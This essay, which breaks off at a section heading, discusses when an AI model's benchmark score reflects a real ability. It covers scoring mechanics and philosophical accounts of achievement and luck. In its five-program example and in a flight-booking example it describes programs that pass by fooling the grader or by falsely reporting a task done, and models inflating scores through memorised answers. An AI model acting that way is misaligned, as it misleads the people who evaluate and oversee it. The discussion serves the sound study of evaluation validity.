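# When a Model's Benchmark Success Counts as a Real Achievement of the Capability

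## Benchmarks, scores and the abilities they are meant to show

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks, with a rule for scoring them, that researchers, companies and governments use to compare artificial intelligence (AI) models. Many benchmarks test large language models, which are programs trained on vast amounts of text to predict how a text continues. People use these models to answer questions, write software and operate other programs. Each task in a benchmark, called an item, may be a sum, a multiple-choice question in biology or a fault in a piece of software. SWE-bench Verified, a programming benchmark, takes its items from fault reports in popular Python projects. A model passes an item when its repair makes the failing tests pass without breaking tests that already passed. Scores on SWE-bench Verified rose from 40% to more than 80% in a single year, according to *Demystifying evals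 for AI agents*, a guide published in January 2026 by Anthropic, which develops the Claude models.

A benchmark score describes a model's results on one list of tasks. Most people who read it want to know something broader, such as whether the model can repair software. The score may not match that broader ability, because a model can get an item right without the ability the item's author meant to test, or get it wrong despite having that ability.

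### From item to score

To test a model on the item "add 47 and 38", the tester first turns it into a prompt, the text the model receives. One item can become many prompts, such as "What is 47 + 38?", "47+38=", or the same sum after three worked examples. The model often also has a scaffold, the prompts, tools, memory and control programs that let it work through a task in many steps. Anthropic points out that a test of such an agent evaluates the model and the scaffold together.

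A tester can present and score the same multiple-choice question in several ways, and the model's answer may change with the method. *Diagnosing Model--Item Interactions in Language Model Benchmarks with LSIRM* (2026) compares three ways of putting 2,399 questions to 18 models. In its constructed example, the right option is "bottlenose dolphin" and one of the wrong options is "common octopus". The tester can list the animals without letters and measure the probability that the model assigns to each name as the next piece of text. The tester can also put letters before the names and still measure the names, or keep that lettered prompt word for word and measure only the letters, such as "(B)" and "(D)". In every case, the most probable option counts as the model's answer. A name's probability is the product of the probabilities of its parts, so a long name starts at a disadvantage against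 a short one. Comparing letters largely removes this disadvantage.

More commonly, the model writes its answer one token at a time (a token is a word, a piece of a word or a short number). At each step the model computes a probability for every token it could write next. The software that runs it then samples a token, which means drawing one at random according to those probabilities, and adds it to the text. Suppose that after "47 + 38 =" a model gives 85 a probability of 0.8, 75 a probability of 0.15, and everything else the remaining 0.05. Given the same prompt repeatedly, it will be right in about four runs out of five. A setting called temperature sharpens or flattens the probabilities before the draw. At temperature zero the software always takes the most likely token, which here is 85.

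*Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) warns that a model's outputs vary somewhat between runs, partly because providers process many requests in batches. This guide to good practice comes from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a group of nine countries and the European Union. It advises testers to run each item several times and to record their settings, including how much reasoning the model may write before it answers, since more reasoning generally raises scores.

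A grader decides whether the model's answer passes. The grader may be a program that compares the answer with a key, another language model that applies written criteria, or a person. Programs are fast and consistent but tend to reject correct answers in an unexpected form. Models handle free text better but do not always give the same verdict twice, and people are slow and expensive. The result also depends on what the grader checks. Anthropic gives the example of an agent that finishes with the message "Your flight has been booked". A grader that reads only this message will pass the agent even if no reservation exists. Checking the airline's database would catch the error.

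Finally the marks become a score. *Fluid Language Model Benchmarking* (2025) breaks the whole procedure into selecting the items, scoring the model on each one, and aggregating the results. The usual aggregate is a plain average. With *n* items, and *s*ᵢ for the share of attempts at item *i* that passed,

score = (*s*₁ + *s*₂ + … + *s*ₙ) / *n*.

A model's score can vary between runs because its answers are sampled. If a model has a 90% chance of passing each of 50 items and a 50% chance on each of 50 others, it will average 70 out of 100 over many runs, but the standard deviation of a single run is about 4 marks. Scores of 66 on one run and 74 on the next would be unremarkable. Testers can also aggregate attempts differently, for example by passing an item if any one of several attempts succeeds, but the score then measures something else.

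An average score also leaves out how consistently models answer the same question and how much the questions differ from each other. *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (2026), from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), describes a set of models that averaged roughly 83% on two groups of tasks, reading simple tables and judging whether arguments are logically valid. On the tables, the models tended to give consistent results on any one question, and the questions differed a good deal from each other. On the arguments, the models were less consistent across attempts at the same question.

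NIST also distinguishes two quantities that a single score might estimate. Benchmark accuracy is how well the model does on the questions in the benchmark, and generalized accuracy is how well it would do on the larger population of similar questions they were drawn from. Estimates of generalized accuracy are more uncertain because the questions were chosen partly by chance, so two models can differ clearly in benchmark accuracy without differing clearly in generalized accuracy. A tester can use these statistics to estimate performance on thousands of questions from a fair sample of 100, but not to determine how the model arrived at its answers.

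### Performance and competence

Cognitive science distinguishes competence, which is what a system knows or is able to do, from performance, which is what it does on a given occasion. The linguist Noam Chomsky introduced the distinction in the 1960s to deal with slips of the tongue. A native English speaker who says "I swimmed yesterday" still knows the past tense of "swim". Firestone, in *Performance vs. competence in human–machine comparisons* (2020), argues that researchers should apply the same distinction to machines, and takes examples from the study of infants and animals. Babies drop their toys as if they did not know that objects fall, yet they stare longer at a puppet show in which an object floats unsupported, so the dropping probably reflects poor motor control. The distinction can also confirm that an ability is missing. Researchers who suspected that chimpanzees only lacked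 the vocal anatomy for speech taught one, Nim Chimpsky, sign language instead, and he still did not acquire its grammar.

A language model can fail a benchmark item even when it has the ability being tested. It may know the answer but not give it in the required format, or the task may be unclear. Anthropic mentions tasks that ask for a script without saying where to save it, while the grader looks in one particular place. When a leading model fails an item on every one of many attempts, Anthropic advises suspecting the item before the model.

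Not everyone thinks that the distinction suits language models. Katzir, whom *Prompting is not a substitute for probability measurements in large language models* (2023) quotes, holds that a model's behaviour directly reflects its competence, so that when it fails, the competence is at fault. That paper proposes a compromise: treat the probabilities that a model assigns to pieces of text as its competence, and its replies to prompts as its performance. There is something to this. van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Large Language Models*, note that a model which cannot reply in the format a test demands may still assign the right answer a higher probability than the wrong ones. But those probabilities depend on the preceding text too, so reading them directly removes one source of interference and leaves others. A more modest version of the distinction is enough for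 judging benchmarks. One model can do well under one prompt and badly under another, and nobody should take either occasion for the whole of what it can do. (Philosophers have tried to define a model's capability more exactly, roughly as what it would reliably succeed at if it tried.)

A model's score, its performance and the intended competence are three different things. The score is a number computed from marks. The performance is what the model did when it earned those marks. The intended competence is the ability that the benchmark's makers or users believe a pass shows. A test has construct validity to the degree that it measures the ability it is said to measure.

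Much of the discussion of competence in machines has been about excusing failures, but performance can also overstate competence. Van Duijn and colleagues observe that a correct answer in a psychological test may come from the ability being tested, from memory of the test, or from superficial cues in the wording. The same is true of a correct answer to an arithmetic problem.

### Five programs with full marks

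A hypothetical test consists of 100 two-digit additions. There are 8,100 such sums, counting 47 + 38 and 38 + 47 separately, so the test covers a little over 1% of them. Its maker wanted answers of many sizes, from 41 to 140, and for convenience numbered each question with its answer. That number appears at the top of each prompt. Five programs take the test, and each scores 100 out of 100.

- The adder works out every sum from the two numbers in the question.
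- The memoriser has stored the answer sheet. It finds the question on the sheet and copies the answer beside it.
- The cue-follower ignores the sum and copies the number at the top of the prompt.
- The guesser picks numbers at random between 20 and 198, the smallest and largest possible answers. With one guess per question it could expect about half a mark in total. The examiner gives it 2,000 guesses per question and credits the best one, which makes full marks about 99.9% certain.
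- The grader-fooler prints the word "solved". The grader fails any answer that contains a wrong number, and this answer contains no number at all.

What does the adder have that the other four lack? And how could an examiner who sees only the scores tell?

The examiner cannot tell the programs apart by their scores, which are identical. Asking more questions helps in some cases. If the examiner asks 47 + 38 as a new question, number 141, the adder prints 85, the memoriser finds nothing on its sheet, and the cue-follower prints 141. But the guesser will almost certainly pass again if it still gets 2,000 guesses, and the grader-fooler will pass as long as the grader stays the same. To catch those two, the examiner has to know how many attempts each mark took and read what the programs wrote.

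*On Evaluating Cognitive Capabilities in Machines (and Other "Alien" Intelligences)*, by the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell, retells the story of Clever Hans, a horse famous in early-1900s Germany for answering arithmetic questions by tapping a hoof. An official inquiry in 1904 judged his abilities genuine. The psychologist Oscar Pfungst found that Hans failed when the questioner did not know the answer or when Hans could not see the questioner's face. Hans was reading small changes in the questioner's expression as cues to stop tapping. He could succeed even when his trainer was absent, and more questions of the same sort would only have added to his score.

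Real language models make it hard to maintain that a program must add as people do to count as adding. *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition* (Kantamneni and Tegmark, 2025) tested three mid-sized models on all 10,000 sums of two numbers from 0 to 99. Llama3.1-8B got 98.0% right, GPT-J 80.5% and Pythia-6.9B 77.2%. Each model represents a number partly as a position along a line and partly as positions on circles that repeat every 2, 5, 10 and 100, which together make a kind of helix. The position on the circle of period 10 gives the last digit. To add, the model combines the helices for the two numbers into the helix for their sum, much as one moves the hand of a clock on from 4 by 3 hours, and reads the answer from there. Removing the helix from GPT-J's internal state for one of the numbers harmed its performance about as much as removing that state entirely, which is good evidence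 that the model uses the helix.

Schools don't teach this method, but its answer depends on both numbers in the right way across the whole range. That seems a better reason to say that a program adds than any resemblance to carrying digits. GPT-J scores 80.5% and the memoriser scores 100%, so ranking them by score would put the program that computes nothing first.

Researchers disagree about the real mechanism, and some think it is a collection of rules of thumb instead of one algorithm. *The Lookahead Limitation* (2025) describes one such rule. A model that writes a sum from left to right must write the first digit before working out the carries from the right, and the paper finds that models look only one digit ahead. This is enough for 147 + 291, where the 4 and the 9 make 13, so the first digit goes up from 3 to 4. It isn't enough for 147 + 255, because the 4 and the 5 make 9, and whether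 that column carries depends on the last one. If a program followed this rule on sums of two two-digit numbers and assumed no carry whenever it could not tell, it would get 360 of the 8,100 wrong, but it would still get full marks on a test that contained none of those. Such a program falls between the adder and the cue-follower. The five are pure cases, and actual models can be mixtures.

### What depends on telling them apart

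Organisations use benchmark results to choose and install AI systems, yet NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* (2026) says that consistent practices for making such tests valid and reproducible "are only beginning to emerge". Mitchell quotes a group of AI scholars who think that companies misdirect public policy and investment by testing narrow tasks and claiming broad abilities such as reasoning. If scores rise partly because models have memorised more of the test answers, that part of the rise is not progress, and the published score does not show how large it is.

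Governments and companies also test whether someone could misuse a model, for example to attack computer networks, and a result above some level may oblige the developer to add safeguards. In these tests, a misleading failure can be worse than a misleading pass. The International Network warns that a tester who does too little to draw out a model's abilities may underestimate them, and a model that failed only because of a clumsy prompt may do better for an attacker who writes a good one. The guesser could also be dangerous even though it cannot add, because with 2,000 tries it would almost certainly open a door that has 179 possible codes.

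## What separates an achievement from a lucky success

Most people would say that the adder earned its full marks and that a lottery winner didn't earn the prize. Yet lottery winners, like the investor Warren Buffett, have made hugely profitable investments, as Hasko von Kriegstein (2019) points out in *Succeeding Competently*. The obvious difference is the amount of luck, and several philosophers have tried to say exactly what that difference consists of. Ethicists study the question because achievements seem to make a life better, and epistemologists, who study knowledge, do so because knowing something may itself be a kind of achievement. Someone who knows the answer to a question, unlike someone who guesses it correctly, has got it right through ability.

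### Accurate, skilful, and accurate because skilful

In *Knowing full well*, Ernest Sosa (2008) assesses an archer's shot in three ways. A shot is accurate if it hits the target, adroit if it shows skill, and apt if it hits the target because of that skill. Suppose a skilled archer shoots well, but a gust of wind pushes the arrow off course, then another gust pushes it back and it hits the bull's-eye. The shot is accurate, and it is adroit because the arrow left the bow at an angle and speed that would normally have taken it to the bull's-eye. But it isn't apt, because the archer's skill doesn't explain why the arrow hit.

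Sosa assesses almost anything with an aim in this way. A belief aims at truth, so it is accurate when it is true, and it is knowledge when it is true because the believer was competent. A poor tennis player's wild ace is a lesser shot than a champion's controlled one. The worth of the target doesn't matter, so a murderer's shot may be excellent as a shot. Sosa even allows that thermostats, hearts and bridges perform well or badly, although he does not regard them as agents that act for reasons.

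Sosa defines competence as a disposition to succeed when one tries, and holds that full competence requires the right seat, shape and situation. John Greco illustrates these with a driver in a review of Sosa's 2021 book, *Epistemic Explanations*. The seat, which Sosa also calls skill, is the set of lasting dispositions that make someone a good driver. Shape means being awake and sober, and situation means a sound road and good weather. A good driver who has been drinking still has the seat but is in the wrong shape, while a good driver on ice is in the wrong situation. Sosa applies the same distinction to archery in *The Virtue Epistemologists. Interview with Ernest Sosa* (2016), where distance and light are part of the situation and tiredness is part of the shape. A model that has an ability but fails because the question is unclear is rather like the good driver on ice.

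The difference between an achievement and a lucky success depends on what it means to succeed because of competence. Sosa says that an apt success manifests the performer's competence, but he treats manifestation as basic and does not analyse it. Von Kriegstein notes that an unfriendly critic could see this as a new name for the old problem.

### Ability as a rate of success

Greco says more about what an ability is. In *Achieving Knowledge* (2010), which von Kriegstein discusses at length, Greco defines an achievement as a success because of ability. He explains ability in terms of possible worlds, which are ways that things could have gone. A possible world is close if little would have had to be different. The definition runs roughly as follows:

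A person has the ability to do X, relative to conditions C and environments E, if and only if they succeed at X at a high rate across the close possible worlds in which C and E hold.

When people say that someone has an ability, they have certain conditions in mind. They say that the baseball player Derek Jeter had the ability to hit fastballs, and they would not count it against him if he failed with sand in his eyes or in a war zone.

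Greco uses "because" to mean that the ability is the salient cause of the success, the one a good explanation would pick out. Salience depends partly on what is normal and partly on the interests of whoever is asking. Von Kriegstein objects that whether Charlemagne's conquest of Saxony was an achievement can't depend on the interests of whoever is discussing it, especially if achievements are valuable in themselves. Greco has since changed his account to require that the ability contribute to the success in a way that would regularly serve the relevant purposes.

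Von Kriegstein also doubts that an ability in Greco's sense can cause anything. Having such an ability means being likely to succeed, which can't be what makes success likely. Greco could answer that the cause is whatever underlies the success rate, such as an archer's training or a program's procedure. That answer seems right, but it means that a success rate alone doesn't explain a success, and one has to find out what produces the rate.

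The case of Ricky, a baseball pitcher, is harder. The bases are full and nobody is out, so he must keep the batter from hitting the ball or walking to first base. Ricky often loses control of his pitches under pressure and has a dreadful record against this batter, so everyone expects him to fail. He strikes the batter out with three well-placed curveballs. Von Kriegstein counts this as an achievement, yet Ricky would have failed in most close possible worlds, so by Greco's definition he did not have the ability. Von Kriegstein concludes that achievers have to act in a way that makes success likely, as Ricky did, but do not have to be the sort of people who are likely to succeed.

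Another philosopher, John Turri, calls a success like Ricky's a "mere attainment" and reserves "achievement" for successes that come from reliable abilities. Whichever term we use, the strikeout is good evidence that Ricky can throw three good curveballs in a row, but poor evidence that he will do it again next week. Similarly, a single pass on a hard benchmark item is poor evidence that the model will pass it again.

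### Intervening luck and environmental luck

Duncan Pritchard (2010), in *Achievements, Luck and Value*, starts from nearly the same idea as Greco. An achievement is a success that happens because one exercises the relevant abilities, not because of an outside factor such as luck. If every other runner in a race pulls up injured, the slowest sprinter's victory is not an achievement in this sense. Pritchard's archer, Archie, also achieves nothing when his arrow hits the target after one freak gust blows it off course and another blows it back. Pritchard calls luck that comes between the exercise of an ability and the success "intervening luck".

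Pritchard then changes the story so that there is no wind. Archie picks one target from several, shoots skilfully and hits it. Unknown to him, every other target has a force field that would have repelled his arrow, so he could easily have failed, just as he could have in the wind. Yet Pritchard thinks this hit is an achievement, because Archie's skill explains it and nothing interfered with the shot. He calls this kind of luck environmental luck, because it lay in Archie's surroundings. He gives another example, a violinist called Viola who plays a difficult piece superbly in a room surrounded by water. The water could have burst through the walls at any moment and stopped her, but it didn't, and her performance is just as much an achievement as it would have been without the danger.

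Pritchard's simple definition counts some very easy successes as achievements. Raising an arm is a success because of ability, but in normal circumstances nobody would call it an achievement. Some easy successes can still be achievements, though, as when Tiger Woods sinks a putt with no trouble. Pritchard therefore keeps the requirement that the success be because of the person's relevant abilities and adds a second one. The person must either show a particularly significant level of ability, as Woods does, or overcome a significant obstacle, such as an injury that makes it hard to raise an arm.

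The revision helps identify which successes deserve admiration. It is of little use to an examiner, who needs to know whether a program got 47 + 38 right by adding, however easy the sum is. Pritchard's simpler definition is better for that purpose.

### Knowing what one is doing

Gwen Bradford (2016), in *Featured Philosop-her*, introduces the subject of her book *Achievement* with examples such as running a marathon and writing a novel. Both are difficult, and difficulty is central to her account. Von Kriegstein (2016), in *Review of Gwen Bradford*, explains that on this account an achievement consists of a difficult activity and a product it competently causes. The product need not be good, so an art heist can be an achievement.

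Difficulty, for Bradford, is purely a matter of effort. Tying shoelaces is easy for most people and difficult for a recent amputee. A conversation in one's own language is complex but takes little effort, so it is not difficult. Only effort above a certain intensity counts, and the amount that makes an activity difficult depends on the kind of activity, being lower for board games than for marathons. Von Kriegstein objects that this neglects skill. By Bradford's measure, Michael Phelps's Olympic gold was no more of an achievement for him than swimming a mile within an hour is for a third-grader. (Whether a machine can make an effort is a separate question.)

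Her account of competence bears more directly on luck. Bradford thinks that people cause something competently when they know enough about how their actions bring it about. She uses justified true belief, meaning a true belief that the person has good reason to hold, as a stand-in for knowledge. Her measure of competence is a fraction:

degree of competence = (weighted sum of the justified true beliefs that the agent has about the activity) / (weighted sum of the justified true beliefs that one could have about it).

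A belief carries more weight if it covers more of the chain of causes. For example, a driver's belief that moving a foot will speed up the car carries more weight than the belief that moving a foot will press the pedal. Someone tying shoes needs fewer beliefs than someone building a complex nanomachine to reach the same level of competence, because there is less to know about tying shoes.

Bradford's own example is Rudy, a good driver who thinks his car runs on AA batteries. She says that Rudy competently drives from one place to another without competently moving the pistons in the engine, and that he would be a more competent driver if he knew how the engine worked. Von Kriegstein accepts everything except the last claim. Knowing about engines might make Rudy a better mechanic, but driving tests don't award extra points for it, nor should they. Rudy's friend Ben knows everything there is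 to know about cars, traffic and the route, but he has never been in a car, and no amount of such knowledge makes him a competent driver. An essay in Epoché Magazine defends Bradford with the case of a truck driver, arguing that an agent's knowledge matters for acts that deserve moral praise. That may be true, but a driving test doesn't assess whether the driver deserves moral praise.

The ethicist Thomas Hurka requires only that agents justifiably believe they will succeed. Von Kriegstein gives the counterexample of Karl, an excellent philosopher who thinks little of his own talent. Karl applies to graduate school because he loves the subject, and leaves as one of the best students his programme has produced in years. He never believed he would succeed, yet he clearly achieved his goal. Von Kriegstein thinks that accounts like Hurka's and Bradford's have the explanation backwards. Good drivers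 have reason to be confident because they are competent, not the other way around. If he is right, a program could be good at a task even if it describes its own method incorrectly.

### Making success likely

Von Kriegstein bases his own condition on the agent's actions. In its rough first version, an agent pursues a goal competently if the goal comes about in most close possible worlds where the agent acts in the same way. Ricky meets this condition because it depends on how he pitched this time rather than how he usually pitches.

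This version counts too many successes as achievements. Suppose Kyle's business is short of cash, and his friend Tony promises to help. Before he does, Tony orders ten thousand litres of beer for an event from a brewery, not knowing that it is Kyle's business. The order solves Kyle's problem, but Tony did not achieve that result, even though he wanted it and made it likely. Von Kriegstein therefore counts only actions that agents take to reach the goal, or take while aware that they make it more likely. The goal does not have to be the agent's main one, so someone who runs to work mostly to avoid being late, and realises that it will also help with losing weight, does achieve the weight loss.

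The two gusts of wind also have practical versions. Oliver wants to be a millionaire by the age of 24 and starts a company that is on course to make him one. Then a new government, elected in a major upset, bans his line of business. His rich uncle is so outraged to learn what the business was that he dies of a heart attack, leaving Oliver most of his money. We could deny that Oliver's success is an achievement by requiring success to remain likely throughout, since the ban ruined his prospects. But that requirement would not exclude Felix, who has the same goal and starts a dating site. Army officers have long been planning a coup, after which they will shut down the internet for half a year and then generously compensate successful online merchants. The coup goes to plan and Felix gets his million. His success was likely throughout, but it came about in a way he knew nothing about.

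Felix could protest that he would have received nothing without building a good business, and von Kriegstein thinks this reply is more plausible than it looks. But von Kriegstein still looks for a condition that excludes Felix. The condition can't simply be that success comes by the expected route. Suppose a trader called Lloyd arranges two bets so that he makes money whether or not a mortgage investment fails. The investment is almost certain to fail, but to his surprise it survives, and he still profits. His profit is an achievement because his plan allowed for both outcomes.

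Von Kriegstein's solution is to ask whether the missing knowledge would have made a difference to the plan. Rudy would have no reason to drive differently if he learned how engines work. Felix would have had reason to change his plans if he had learned of the coup. The final condition has two parts:

- The agent's actions make success likely.
- The agent has good reason to think the plan a good one, and there is no unforeseen event that would have removed this reason if the agent had foreseen it, unless another actual event would have restored it.

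The exception at the end is for cases such as a ban that the courts strike down immediately. As worded, though, it seems to count the archer's hit after two gusts of wind as an achievement. The archer's skilful shot made a hit likely. Foreseeing only the gust that blew the arrow off course would have given the archer a reason not to shoot, but foreseeing both gusts would have restored the reason to shoot. Felix's success counts again for the same reason, because the compensation makes up for the coup. The wording probably needs fixing. Von Kriegstein says that it expresses two simple ideas, which are easier to defend: the agent's actions make success likely, and the agent takes them for that reason.

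Any such condition is hard to reconcile with success against the odds. When four roughly equal runners race, each has about a one in four chance of winning, yet winning would normally be an achievement. Von Kriegstein considers three answers. One is that the winner achieved something else, such as finishing in a certain time, and was lucky to win. This keeps the condition but departs from what people ordinarily mean by an achievement.

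One could instead lower the threshold for competence when a goal is difficult. Baseball players often fail to get a hit, so actions that produce one in about a third of close possible worlds might be competent. Someone trying to arrive at the ballpark on time should succeed in, say, 99.5% of them. Most epistemologists accept a moving threshold. Von Kriegstein prefers to give up the threshold and say that people reach their goals more or less competently. He argues that if difficulty makes an achievement more valuable, as several ethicists think, then a threshold that falls as difficulty rises would count the difficulty twice.

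An examiner has a more practical reason to treat achievement as a matter of degree. If the threshold is success in one third of similar cases, a program that succeeds in 40% of them gets the same label as one that succeeds in 95%, though few people would trust both with the same job.

### The dispute over environmental luck

Philosophers disagree about whether Archie achieves anything when he happens to choose the only target without a force field. The disagreement began with a similar case about knowledge. Barney looks at a barn and correctly believes that it is a barn, unaware that most of the apparent barns nearby are façades. Pritchard and many others think that Barney doesn't know it is a barn, because he could easily have been wrong. If his true belief is still an achievement, as Pritchard holds, then knowledge can't simply be a kind of achievement. Greco's *Knowledge and success from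 ability* (2009) defends the view that knowledge is success through ability, while allowing that barn façades need a different treatment from other puzzle cases.

In *A Problem for Pritchard's Anti-Luck Virtue Epistemology*, J. Adam Carter argues that Pritchard conflates the fact that Archie hit a target with the fact that the shot he fired was successful. Carter grants that Archie's skill explains why he hit the target but denies that it explains why the shot was successful. He relies on the general principle that a success is not primarily creditable to a person's abilities if, holding fixed everything those abilities contributed, the person fails in most close possible worlds.

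Carter supports the principle with a golfer, Phil, who hits the ball into the hole from 300 yards. Phil deserves credit for a clean shot towards the pin, but everyone, including Phil, knows the ball went in by luck. Most equally good shots would have stopped somewhere near the hole. Carter says the same of Archie, because in most close possible worlds Archie shoots just as well at one of the other targets and the force field stops his arrow. On this view, environmental luck does undermine achievement, and Barney's case doesn't threaten the idea that knowledge is a kind of achievement.

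If Phil the golfer and Archie the archer each shot equally well at the same target again, Phil would almost certainly miss and Archie would almost certainly hit it. This difference weakens the comparison between them. Carter gets his result only by letting the target vary, while Pritchard gets his by holding it fixed.

Which of them is right seems to depend on what Archie was supposed to do. Sosa distinguishes competitors, who must shoot when their turn comes, from hunters, who also have to choose their shots well. If Archie was competing and someone assigned him the target, he did everything the task required through skill. If the task included choosing a good target, he chose at random and got lucky. Other critics of Pritchard make a related argument that the puzzle cases differ in how many abilities a performance draws on, and so in what it takes to earn full credit.

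Sosa says that a shot can be apt however fragile the conditions that made it possible. He imagines a hunter who has been drinking and shoots in a storm. The hunter is still just sober enough, and the wind happens to drop. Sosa says the shot is apt, although it was a bad risk to take. In a similar example, which Greco takes from Sosa's later book, a fielder who makes a fine catch gets full credit even if the lights could easily have gone out.

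In one such case from the later book, Simone is a fighter pilot whose trainers often put her in a flight simulator without telling her, so she thinks she is flying a real mission. On a day when she really is flying, her judgments are competent and correct, but she could easily have been in the simulator. Sosa holds that she has knowledge but lacks what he calls secure knowledge. This distinction seems the most useful way to handle environmental luck in a test. An examiner can ask whether an ability produced this success and, separately, whether it would have produced success in similar cases.

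### Sorting the five programs

A success can be free of luck without being an achievement. Pritchard (2012), in *Anti-Luck Virtue Epistemology*, describes a man called Temp who learns the temperature of a room by reading a thermometer. The thermometer is broken and its reading fluctuates at random, but whenever Temp looks, a hidden helper adjusts the heating so that the room matches the reading. Temp is certain to be right every time, so his success is not luck, but it is due to the helper rather than to his ability to tell the temperature. Someone who only ruled out luck would wrongly credit Temp with the success. Pritchard concludes that excluding luck and requiring ability are separate conditions, at least for knowledge.

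In arithmetic, a success can be lucky even though the answer is necessarily true. In Pritchard's example, Mathema works out 12 × 13 on a broken calculator that produces numbers at random, and it happens to show 156. Her belief seems safe in the sense that 12 × 13 could not have been anything else, but Pritchard also considers what else she might have come to believe by the same method. The calculator could easily have shown a different number, and then she would have been wrong. To check a program that gets a sum right, an examiner likewise has to consider what its procedure would produce on other runs and other sums.

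The adder passes this check, because its procedure gives the right answer to any of the 8,100 possible sums and explains each mark it earns. The guesser is harder to judge. Any one guess has a 1 in 179 chance of being right, so each correct guess is a fluke, but the total is not a fluke because the guesser makes enough attempts that full marks are almost certain.

The cue-follower resembles Temp. It reads numbers reliably, and its answers are sure to be right as long as the test's maker keeps doing the addition for it and numbering each question with the answer.

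The model that fools the grader never gives a sum, so in Sosa's terms its answers are not even accurate, unless the aim was to collect marks. Von Kriegstein observes that people often include part of the method in the goal. A mountaineer, for example, wants to reach the summit by climbing, not merely to stand on it. Likewise, the maker of an addition test wants models to pass by giving correct sums.

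The memoriser retrieves correct answers skilfully, and they are correct because of that skill. No wind or hidden helper intervenes. If "ability" means any reliable way of getting marks, the memoriser has as good a claim to an achievement as the adder. It lacks one only because the test was meant to measure addition, and looking up stored answers is a different ability. Pritchard's definition excludes the memoriser by requiring "relevant" abilities. An examiner therefore has to name the ability before deciding whether a pass is an achievement of it.

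A claim about an ability also needs to specify the range of cases, because in Greco's definition an ability is always relative to conditions and environments. The memoriser's success rate at giving sums is 100% if the environment is the 100 questions on the answer sheet, but only a little over 1% if it is all 8,100 sums.

Some programs have part of the relevant ability. The program described earlier, which looks only one digit ahead and assumes no carry when it can't tell, gets 47 + 51 right. It would also get 47 + 50 and 47 + 52 right, but it would get all seven sums from 47 + 53 to 47 + 59 wrong. Its pass on 47 + 51 is something like Archie's environmental luck, except that a force field would stop any archer's arrow, whereas only a program with this weakness would fail these seven sums. There is a case for giving the program credit, because its rule does explain the correct answer. But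 anyone who inferred from this pass that the program could add 47 to any number in the fifties would be wrong about seven of the ten sums.

Changing the purpose of the test can reverse the verdicts. If the maker had wanted to test recall of the answer sheet, the memoriser's full marks would have been an achievement. The adder would also have scored 100, but not through recall, because it had stored none of the answers.

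## Whether a model can achieve anything, and whose success it is

In March 2016, DeepMind's Go program AlphaGo beat the grandmaster Lee Sedol four games to one. In the second game it made a move that baffled the commentators. According to the Prindle Institute, AlphaGo estimated that a human would play that move about once in 10,000 times. If a person had beaten Lee like this, we would readily call it an achievement. AlphaGo is a harder case because philosophers developed their accounts of achievement with people in mind.

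### A Go program as an achiever

Kieval (2023), in *Artificial achievements*, argues that AlphaGo's victory has the essential features Bradford attributes to an achievement, because it involved a difficult activity that competently caused a product. Kieval also holds that the achievement belongs to the system itself. Such systems often succeed through novel processes that their designers cannot understand, so it would be odd to credit the designers with the moves. DeepMind's engineers do deserve credit for making a program that plays well, as a teacher does for a good pupil, but the program still won the game, just as the pupil would have.

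One obstacle to a model achieving anything is difficulty, which Bradford explains in terms of effort. Dunkle (2019), in *The Competition Account of Achievement-Value*, says that Bradford treats effort as a basic feature of first-person experience. On this view, if AlphaGo feels nothing, it finds nothing difficult. Karlan (2023), in *Human achievement and artificial intelligence*, reaches a similar conclusion without relying on feelings. Such a program can play millions of games in the time a person needs to play tens or hundreds, so Go seems to be extremely easy for it.

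Dunkle thinks Bradford is wrong to measure difficulty by the achiever's own effort. On Bradford's account, an essayist could make an essay a greater achievement by injecting capsaicin, the substance that makes chillies burn, before writing it, and a virtuoso violinist who plays a demanding piece with ease would achieve little. Dunkle instead counts an activity as difficult if the average competitor would have to put in sufficiently more effort than an average activity of that kind requires. There need not be an actual contest. Writing a groundbreaking philosophy book counts as difficult because the average philosopher would struggle to do it.

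By that measure, beating Lee was extremely difficult, however easily AlphaGo did it. This assumes that the comparison is with human Go players, since later Go programs could beat him easily. But Dunkle's account allows lucky successes to be valuable achievements, because a lucky winner has also done something that others would find hard. An examiner can't accept that, because full marks on a hard test would then count as a fine achievement even for a program that guessed every answer.

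Competence is another obstacle. Bradford explains it in terms of justified true beliefs, and Karlan doubts that AlphaGo has the kind of beliefs or desires needed to act on reasons. But Karlan also finds Bradford's explanation unconvincing and prefers one based on capacities and dispositions, like Sosa's, which a program could satisfy much more easily. Bradford points out that if achievement requires knowledge, then knowledge can't be a kind of achievement without circularity. An examiner who adopted her condition would have a similar problem. Before crediting a model with any answer, the examiner would need another test to establish what the model knows about its own method.

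The value of achievements matters less here. Bradford thinks achievements are valuable because they exercise the rational will, which she regards as a distinctively human capacity. Kieval concludes that if machines achieve things without that capacity, some achievements may have no value. That may be right, but a success without value can still be informative. Karlan observes that a fighter jet could outpace Usain Bolt over 400 metres without making it any less of an achievement to be the fastest human sprinter. Timing the jet would still show how fast it flies.

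The objection from intention is more troublesome. Navarro (2015), in *No achievement beyond intention*, argues that only intentional actions and their intended effects can be achievements. A child whose parents do all the homework may pass the course but hasn't achieved the pass. Navarro thinks that abilities themselves involve intention, because they are dispositions at our disposal, so pumping blood isn't one of a person's abilities, however reliably the heart does it.

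Navarro's idea of intention is deliberately undemanding and requires no plan or conscious thought. Navarro compares it to a spider moving its legs on purpose, in ways that the spider controls and that respond to its goals. AlphaGo's moves respond to the position on the board in ways that tend to win the game, so it may not be absurd to group it with the spider. But Navarro also describes an agent's aim as what the agent would say it was doing if asked, and neither the spider nor AlphaGo could answer.

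One of Navarro's examples is useful even to someone who thinks models have no intentions. Cecile gives money to a collection for her nephew's school, which she thinks needs better classrooms and a library. She doesn't know that the money will pay for a new gym, and she would have refused if she had known. Navarro says that she achieved helping the school but not helping it to build a gym, so what she did was an achievement under one description and not under another.

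The same is true of the cue-follower, the program that copies the number at the top of each prompt. "It gave the right sum" and "it copied the label" both describe what it did with 47 + 38. Changing the label but not the sum changes its answer, which shows that it was copying rather than adding. Epoché Magazine suggests that a teacher could ask a student to explain an answer, to check that it wasn't an accident. An explanation is weaker evidence when it comes from a language model, which can write a plausible one however it reached the answer.

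So a claim about capability requires only part of the philosophers' concept, which is that the success comes about because of the ability the claim names. The model doesn't have to feel effort, exercise a will or deserve praise. Karlan could accept this and still deny that AlphaGo achieves anything in the sense that interests ethicists.

### Credit shared with others

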